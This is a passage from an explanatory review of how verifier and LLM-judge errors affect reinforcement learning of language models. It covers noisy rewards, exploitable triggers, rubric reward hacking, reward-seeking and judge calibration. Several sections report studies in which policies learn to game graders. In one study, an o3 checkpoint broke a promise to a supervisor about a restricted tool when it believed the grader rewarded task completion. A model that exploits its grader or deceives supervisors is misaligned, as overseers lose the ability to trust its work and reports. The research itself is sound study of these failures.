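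A verifier with J = 0.7 can give most of its rewards to wrong answers. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to a hard problem and 10% of them are right. The verifier rewards 80 of the 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.17. Subtracting this average from an answer's reward, as GRPO does, gives the answer's *advantage*. Right answers have a mean advantage of +0.63 and wrong ones −0.07, compared with +0.90 and −0.10 under a perfect verifier. The advantages are 30% smaller, but the policy still moves toward right answers.

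The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ. In this example, the errors raise σ from 0.30 to 0.38, and the gap falls to 56% of what a perfect verifier would give.

### When J reaches zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a policy changes under such a verifier. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. In the simplest case, GRPO changes p at the rate

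−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, p shrinks toward zero and noise only slows the process. By the researchers' estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn rewards equally often, and the policy has no reason to move either way. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more, and further training makes the policy worse.

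With a KL penalty, the policy converges to a point that depends on J, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, without a KL penalty. They randomly flipped the test suites' pass/fail results and trained for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

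| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The researchers acknowledge that the results can't show that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones, because training stopped long before any run leveled off.

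In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula suggests that this is because false positives leave a smaller gap, J/σ. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a 70% false positive rate makes σ 0.44, while a 70% false negative rate makes it 0.19, so the gap is more than twice as large with the false negatives. The theory predicts the reverse when the policy's accuracy is nearly perfect, but accuracy in these runs was far lower.

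### Errors that change every time

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) examines whether the pattern of random errors matters as well as the rate. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, so the results for each problem form a table with 16 rows and three columns. The researchers flipped the results in single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire table. With 10% noise, the final validation scores were as follows:

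| What each error flips | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% |
| All results for a problem | 88.3% |
| One test's result for all 16 programs | 88.1% |
| All test results for one program | 86.3% |
| One test result for one program | 85.2% |

Most of these rows rest on only two runs, but the smaller errors seem to do more damage. Flipping a group's whole table reverses every advantage without changing its size. If this happens 10% of the time, the average training signal keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. Flipping individual programs at the same rate weakens the signal further because it also raises σ. For a problem that the policy solves once in 16 attempts, the J/σ formula implies that the signal falls to about 54% of its original strength.

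The widely quoted tolerance figures come from flips of the whole table, the mildest noise pattern. Averaged over two late evaluations, scores stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0% at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score fell by 8.3 points at 40% noise and by 30.1 points at 50%.

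Plesner and colleagues drew new grading errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that earned a reward once would usually fail the next time. They say their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". They came closer to modeling them when they had a language model predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the result with the smaller judge looks like reward overoptimization.

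### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted persistent grading errors. They call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, so the error rates for right and wrong answers stay constant during training. The probability of a *systematic* error also depends on the prompt and the response, so its rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it.

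They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one grading error at a time and still measure true accuracy. After 500 steps, they tested the policies on 500 new sums.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
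| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

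Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when training has a fixed length, a delay can lower the final result, as it did for OLMo (80.0%). Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. This included nearly all correct answers at first, so J was close to zero and the theory for random errors would predict almost no learning. Yet Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic. OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

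Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer was earning a reward by about step 50. Once all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and learning stops. Accuracy plateaued well below that of the clean run.

With the "python" trigger, accuracy collapsed. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the false positive rate was very low and J was close to 1. The policy then learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of working through the sum. The initial J was therefore misleading in both cases, since it was close to 1 here and near zero for a verifier that the policy learned from.

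### Why some triggers are worse than others

The trigger "Certainly" did less harm than "python" because a policy can open with "Certainly!" and still solve the problem correctly. Egashira and colleagues measure how compatible a trigger is with correct answers using the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a correct verifier. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the others. They trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run, and found that the harm also depended on the trigger's initial frequency.

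| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Under the last trigger, the policy kept repeating the prompt without answering it. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy dropped it. A response with the trigger earns a reward of 1, the same as a right answer without it. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several types of response earn the same reward, GRPO concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. This probably explains why a common trigger can displace right answers while a rare one dies out.

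Reducing a verifier's overall error rate can make the trained policy less accurate. One experiment changed the verifier that accepted nearly right answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but made the final accuracy worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the policy learned to guess consistently high or consistently low.

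An unreliable trigger is harder to exploit. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, learning was slow but accuracy didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the policy did not learn to use the trigger. The effect of an error also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word had no effect on it. But it could already produce nearly right answers, and accepting those as correct made its accuracy collapse at almost every tolerance tested. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

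### False positives in a real test suite

Hand-written triggers like these may be easier to exploit than the blind spots of a working verifier. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with MBPP's existing grading errors. MBPP has about three tests per problem, so some wrong programs pass, and the same wrong program passes every time. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one set of Qwen coding models on the original tests and another on the extra ones, with 250 problems, 400 steps and five runs each. Before the main runs, Zhang preregistered the outcome measure and the largest loss that would count as harmless, 1.5 percentage points.

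The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training but scored 0.20 points lower on held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the loss. The original tests overstated progress, but training on them did not measurably harm the policy. This is only weakly reassuring, because both sets of models improved by less than 3 points, and a loss of 0.75 would be a sizable part of that gain.

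Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were truly wrong. The others failed for reasons such as invalid inputs or mistakes in the extra tests, so the stricter verifier also had false negatives.

The share of rewards going to false positives did not grow during training. It also didn't grow over 800 steps in longer runs with two other model families, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the wrong programs looked like honest attempts. Each blind spot was also specific to one problem, so the policy had no general habit to learn. Mishandling empty lists in one exercise doesn't help earn a reward in the next, whereas "Certainly" earns a reward on every sum.

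### Where the studies agree and conflict

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the effect on training depends more on the kind of error than on its frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, false positives that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and persistent errors that it can't trigger do limited or gradual damage. This explains most of the apparent conflict between a paper with "good enough" in its title, referring to an imperfect verifier, and one by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang with "destructive" in its title, referring to noisy data. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Those errors are persistent and easy for the model to reproduce, and they reduced performance by 1.5 points at a noise rate of 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

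Some results don't fit the predictions based on J. In one study, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. In another study, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, although J was zero. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have memorized parts of the benchmark, or a detail of the training algorithm may have reinforced a useful behavior it already had. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so a peculiarity of this family could distort much of the evidence.

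The review also describes working judges with blind spots as general as the one for "Certainly". Some LLM judges approve a response that is just a colon. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Remedies

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct verifier on one step in ten, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct answers, so the faulty verifier rewarded every response and gave no training signal, and the policy learned only from the correct verifier. This method could suit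 a developer who can run an expensive check on only some of the data and can tolerate the trigger in the policy's outputs.

It helps to check before training whether test suites let wrong programs pass. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

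An LLM judge can be trained on the responses that fool it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this training prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct the update so that random errors cancel on average, as with the corrected loss for preference labels. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, and nobody has tested it against false positives that a policy can trigger. Only seven of the reviewed studies tested any defense against such errors during reinforcement learning.

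### From checkable answers to open-ended text

The tolerance for random noise probably doesn't carry over to learned reward models. A reward model's scores are fixed once its training ends, so if it overrates a response, it will overrate that response every time. Its errors are therefore systematic when it is used to train a policy, even if they came from random mistakes in its own training labels. An LLM judge that samples its verdicts adds some random error, but its average verdict can still be biased.

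A scalar reward also encourages exploitation more than a right-or-wrong verdict does. Under the "Certainly" verifier, a right answer scored 1 with or without the word. But a reward model that favors cheerfulness scores a cheerful answer higher even when the answer is already excellent, so training keeps reinforcing cheerfulness.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested planted errors in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and health questions. An LLM judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a certain feature. Each run used one feature: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise.

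The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally found the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good responses, which agrees with the arithmetic results on rare triggers. In instruction following, it started exploiting the favored words after 116 steps, but it took 478 steps to start exploiting self-praise, which tended to accompany worse responses. The researchers suspect that the feature in the other two runs was too rare for the policy to discover.

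Exploiting the bonus reduced the quality of the model's responses. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a bonus, and between 23.7% and 27.3% after learning to exploit one. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an LLM judge, sometimes hardly changed. The researchers suspect that this judge also gave higher scores for some of the features the bonus rewarded, which would hide the drop in quality.

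These experiments show that a simple, general bias in a judge can have the same effect in prose tasks as a keyword had in arithmetic. They don't measure how often real judges have biases this easy to find. The bonus was large, and the "unbiased" judge was also a language model with unknown faults, so the measure of true quality was imperfect.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the biases they share. Its method also discards the responses on which the judges disagree most, which the paper warns could remove cases where a single judge has correctly spotted a safety problem.

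A judge's error rates may also change as the policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Similarly, in an exploratory test by Zhang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguished false positives from correct programs with an AUROC of 0.89 when a small model had written the programs, but only 0.62 when it had written them itself. Another company's model did no better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs, so they may have been harder to judge.

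### Does the policy act on beliefs about its grader?

A policy can learn to write "Certainly" because responses with that word received more reward, without representing anything about the verifier. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking policy behaves the same as one that does what its developers want.

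Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles and papers according to which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact Python notation, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

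grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it follows the user's. Both copies read about both styles, so mere exposure to a style can't explain the gap. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe such a statement, or might recognize it as a test.

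Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew over the course of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the developer, or either of them against an invented EU regulation, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better.

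The effect also appeared in an evaluation of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

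| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded training had made it more honest.

The researchers checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit its graders. The gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5. This result matched Redwood's view that the Kimi version had learned to exploit graders less thoroughly.

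The o3 results come from intermediate checkpoints of a single training run, not from OpenAI's released model, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. They still suggest a limit to the reassuring results on rare errors. In the arithmetic experiments, a rare trigger that went with wrong answers did no harm because the policy hardly ever produced it by chance. A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader might use such a trigger deliberately after reading about it, even if the trigger had never earned it a reward. None of the experiments with planted errors tested this possibility.

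## Overconfident judges and calibrated rewards

An LLM judge can be wrong about how likely its verdicts are to be right. If the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, it is overconfident. Overconfidence matters to anyone who accepts a judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to people for review. It matters less often in training than one might expect, because several common methods use only part of the information in a score.

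### How overconfident judges are

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One response in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking the judge for a number from 0 to 100, by counting how many of its ten verdicts agreed with the majority, and by reading the probabilities it gave to the two options.

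| Judge | Accuracy | Error of stated confidence | Error of repeated verdicts | Error of option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

The errors are expected calibration errors in percentage points, and accuracy is measured on verdicts given with a stated confidence. GPT-4o did no better than a coin flip. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 89%, the sum of its accuracy and calibration error. Asking the same model ten times usually didn't help, because a model with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong verdict each time.

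Tian and colleagues also had one model read all the judges' verdicts and explanations and then decide. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy was 86.3% and the calibration error was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for a simple majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy was still 49.7% and the calibration error was 44.1 points, so the method depends heavily on the model that makes the final decision.

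A judge's calibration error depends on how hard the questions are. A judge that gives every verdict 90% confidence has no calibration error on a benchmark where it is right 90% of the time, but an error of 25 percentage points on one where it is right 65% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) found this pattern when comparing JudgeBench with the easier RewardBench.

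| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Majority of ten | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64.4% | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 79.7% | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89.0% | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 93.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last three columns again give calibration errors in percentage points. The linear probe is a single layer that takes the judge's internal activations at the end of its text and predicts whether the verdict is right. The researchers trained it on 4,000 judgments by minimizing the Brier score. It was better calibrated than stated confidence on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench, where it was underconfident.

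The probe improved the level of confidence more than the detection of mistakes. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for separating Qwen's right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. For Llama 70B, both were about 0.58. A developer who wanted to send the 10% most doubtful verdicts to a person would therefore gain little from switching to the probe.

A judge may be especially overconfident about its own writing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, whether or not it was correct. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to 0% in those presented as the user's and up to 60% in those presented as their own. This could affect systems such as DeepSeek-V4, in which the policy grades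 its own answers, although a developer can present those answers as someone else's.

### Position bias

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which the options appear, which researchers call *position bias*. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.60, a log-odds of 0.41. A biased judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. It gives A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.36 when A comes second, so it prefers the first answer in both cases.

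The remedy is to ask the question in both orders and average the two probabilities for A, which gives 0.58. As long as the bias is equally strong in both orders, this average is above 0.5 exactly when the unbiased probability is, so the verdict no longer depends on the order. The average is slightly too close to 0.5. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the unbiased 0.60 exactly in this example.

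Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured the effect in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. One of their judges reads the probabilities a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gives to the option letters. Without averaging, this judge's accuracy was 5.4 percentage points lower on PPE, a benchmark of model answers, and 8.8 points lower on RM-Bench.

Averaging over both answer orders doubles the number of times the judge runs, and it removes only the preference for a position. A preference for longer answers remains because it favors the longer answer in either position. Position bias does less harm when a judge grades one response at a time, with "correct" always listed before "incorrect". The bias then shifts all the scores in the same direction, and GRPO cancels much of the shift by subtracting the group's mean.

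### When calibration matters for training

Rescaling a judge's scores with any strictly increasing function doesn't change their order. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that it doesn't change the AUROC either, so a judge that ranks well may still be poorly calibrated.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, but GRPO also uses their size. Suppose the policy writes two answers whose true chances of being right are 0.6 and 0.4, and an overconfident judge scores them 0.95 and 0.05. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean score, the advantages are ±0.45 instead of ±0.10, so training pushes the two answers apart 4.5 times as strongly as it should.

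The original GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages ±1 in both cases, so calibration makes no difference here. With more than two answers, the division cancels the effect of overconfidence if it widens all the gaps between scores by the same factor, but not if it widens some gaps more than others.

A judge that exaggerates reward gaps more on some prompts than on others is harder to correct than one that exaggerates them uniformly, and it can train the policy to be less accurate. Suppose checking each answer by a second method raises the chance of being right by 0.2 on algebra problems but lowers it by 0.3 on long geometry problems, where the policy runs out of space. The two kinds are equally common, and the policy learns to check either both kinds or neither. With calibrated rewards, the effects sum to 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the policy learns not to check.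 If the judge exaggerates the gaps by a factor of 4.5 on algebra only, the sum is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, so the policy learns to check and becomes less accurate overall.

Even a well-calibrated judge can have a spurious preference. Suppose half the answers it scores at 0.8 are plain and half are cheerful, and that 90% of the plain answers are right but only 70% of the cheerful ones are. The score is correct on average but too high for the cheerful answers. If training makes the policy more cheerful for some other reason, the accuracy of answers scored at 0.8 falls toward 70% while the judge keeps giving them the same score. Developers therefore need to check calibration on the policy's own answers during training, not only on a fixed test set.

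### Platt scaling

A common way to calibrate a judge is *Platt scaling*, which passes its probability p through a function with two adjustable numbers:

r = σ(a·log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

This is logistic regression with the judge's log-odds as the only feature, fitted on responses known to be right or wrong. The number a scales the log-odds, and b shifts them. In the example of the two answers, a = 0.14 and b = 0 would turn scores of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.60 and 0.40. Temperature scaling is the simpler version in which b is always zero. As long as a is positive, neither method can change the order of the answers, so neither can fix a judge that prefers the wrong ones.

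Calibration fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. Platt fits carried over from another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new task. Each Platt fit used only 24 labeled answers, so some of the harm probably came from small samples.

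They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task. Suppose the answers to the new task could be right either 25% or 75% of the time, and nothing in the answers or the judge's scores shows which. Any method's probabilities will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average in one of the two cases.

### Training on a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at FuturixAI, trained a policy with a calibrated judge built by their company as its only source of reward. The judge is a "decision model", a Qwen model with an added output layer that turns its internal activations into a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The company trained this layer on general decisions rather than preference data.

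The researchers give the judge a mathematics problem and a response and ask whether the final answer is correct. The judge doesn't see the reference answer or write a critique. They ask twice, once with the options in each order, average the two probabilities of "correct", and calibrate the average with Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training. The "about a hundred labels" in the abstract refers to the paper's offline tests, not this experiment.

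The researchers used the resulting probability as the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, for 100 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems from a set of 5,584. The researchers used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward affected the update. They then tested the trained model on the 500 problems in MATH500.

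| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Judge's calibration error during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

Training with the decision model as the reward worked about as well as training with the answer key. The random reward produced a gain of only 0.65 points, which could be chance, so the improvement came from the judge's scores and not from reinforcement learning in general. This control matters for Qwen models because random rewards have sometimes raised their scores. The policies trained on the decision model and the answer key also began writing longer solutions, while the length of the other two policies' solutions hardly changed.

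### Did calibration help?

The evidence that calibration itself helped depends on the comparison with the softmax judge, which uses the same Qwen model and prompt but reads the probabilities of the option letters. The policy trained on the decision model was 1.3 points more accurate than the policy trained on the softmax judge, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1. Each reward had only one training run, and halfway through training the softmax policy was ahead by 0.9 points. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy, and list their hypothesis on this point as only partly supported.

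Even a clear difference would not have shown whether calibration matters. The researchers also averaged the softmax judge's scores over both orders and gave it a Platt fit on the same labels, so the experiment compares two ways of reading a judgment out of a model. Testing calibration would require training on the same judge with and without its Platt fit. Removing the fit would probably have made little difference for the decision model. Its fitted slope a was 1.04, so the fit hardly changed the spacing of the log-odds and mostly lowered all the scores together, a shift that GRPO largely cancels. For the softmax judge, a was 0.72, so the fit also shrank the gaps between answers' scores.

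The calibration errors of 0.074 and 0.141 came from underconfidence. The decision model's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and the softmax judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. Any part of this shortfall shared by all eight answers to a problem had no effect on the policy.

The decision model also ranked answers better, which could help whether or not its scores were calibrated. When only one of the eight answers was right, it gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax judge. But in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so neither judge could rank a right answer above a wrong one. Because better ranking could help in fewer than half the groups, a small improvement in accuracy is about what one would expect.

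Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of reward hacking, since the decision model's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. However, their test ran for only 100 steps. In the rubric experiments with planted bonuses, policies began exploiting the judge between steps 68 and 478, so the test could easily have ended before exploitation began.

### Failure on hard problems

The researchers ran another experiment on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight. To distinguish between failed attempts, they asked the decision model which step contained the first error and gave partial credit for the steps before it:

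reward = r + (1 − r)·0.5·(expected share of steps before the first error)

The flagged steps often contained real errors. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted a failed solution just before the flagged step, but only 6.9% of the time when it restarted just after it. Restarting before or after a randomly chosen step made almost no difference.

After 50 training steps, the policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key. The gap could be due to chance, but accuracy on the training problems was lower too. The decision model had become overconfident on these problems. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were.

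A change in the share of correct answers could explain much of this. In the data used for the Platt fit, 36% of the answers were correct. If hard problems differed only in having fewer correct answers, b should fall by 1.01, the difference in log-odds between 36% and 17%, and a score of 0.50 should become 0.27. The same reasoning explains the underconfidence on the full training set, where the policy was probably right much more often than 36% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this in training.

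They argue that overconfidence caused the weaker result, but this is less clear. If a judge scores every answer to a problem too high by the same amount, the error cancels out in GRPO. They also point out that right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. But these figures imply an overall average of 0.46, well above 0.28, so the rewards must include the partial credit, which deliberately raises the reward for wrong answers.

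The decision model was also worse at identifying right answers on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.96 on the full set. It gave a probability above 0.5 to about 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were so common, about two in five of the answers above 0.5 were wrong. Recalibration could lower these scores but couldn't improve the judge's ability to identify which answers were wrong.

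The decision model is also overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 before the Platt fit were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the limits of reading code without running it.

### Rewards that favor confident wording

A policy can also be overconfident, stating more confidence in its answers than their accuracy justifies. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced some of this overconfidence to reward models. They made two copies of responses from RewardBench and added a line stating the writer's confidence, from 0 to 3 in one copy and from 7 to 10 in the other. The reward models they tested consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. These counterfactual pairs showed that stated confidence was a spurious feature.

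To test whether the policy learned the bias, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using PPO. Some prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The table shows the model's calibration error when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.208 | 0.093 | 0.461 |
| No requests for confidence | 0.173 | 0.068 | 0.425 |
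| Requests for confidence, ordinary reward model | 0.222 | 0.096 | 0.548 |
| Same requests, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.399 |

The last two rows are the best test because they differ only in the reward model. Correcting it reduced the error on all three sets of questions. The paper also says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but here the error fell when the training prompts didn't ask for confidence. The bias seems to affect the policy mainly when it can earn reward during training by stating a high number.

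To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it to prefer high confidence on responses that people had chosen and low confidence on those that people had rejected. In another method, they removed the confidence statement before scoring the response and then adjusted the reward:

reward = r + 2·(r − average r)·(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and the average is over recent responses. This reduced the error on CommonsenseQA to 0.046. But for any given response the reward changes linearly with s, so it is always highest at s = 0 or s = 1. A policy that fully optimized it would state 100% confidence when it expected an above-average response and 0% otherwise, even if its actual confidence were 70%.

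### Rewards that ignore confidence

A policy can become overconfident even with a perfect verifier. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't train the policy to state its confidence accurately. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with several that do depend on confidence, using three small models. The reward for correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident policies.

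One alternative subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the policy states confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². When the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p·(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)·c² = p² − (c − p)²

The policy's expected reward is highest when it states c = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the reward also favors more accurate answers. In the experiments, policies trained with this reward were well calibrated and about as accurate as those trained with the reward for correctness alone.

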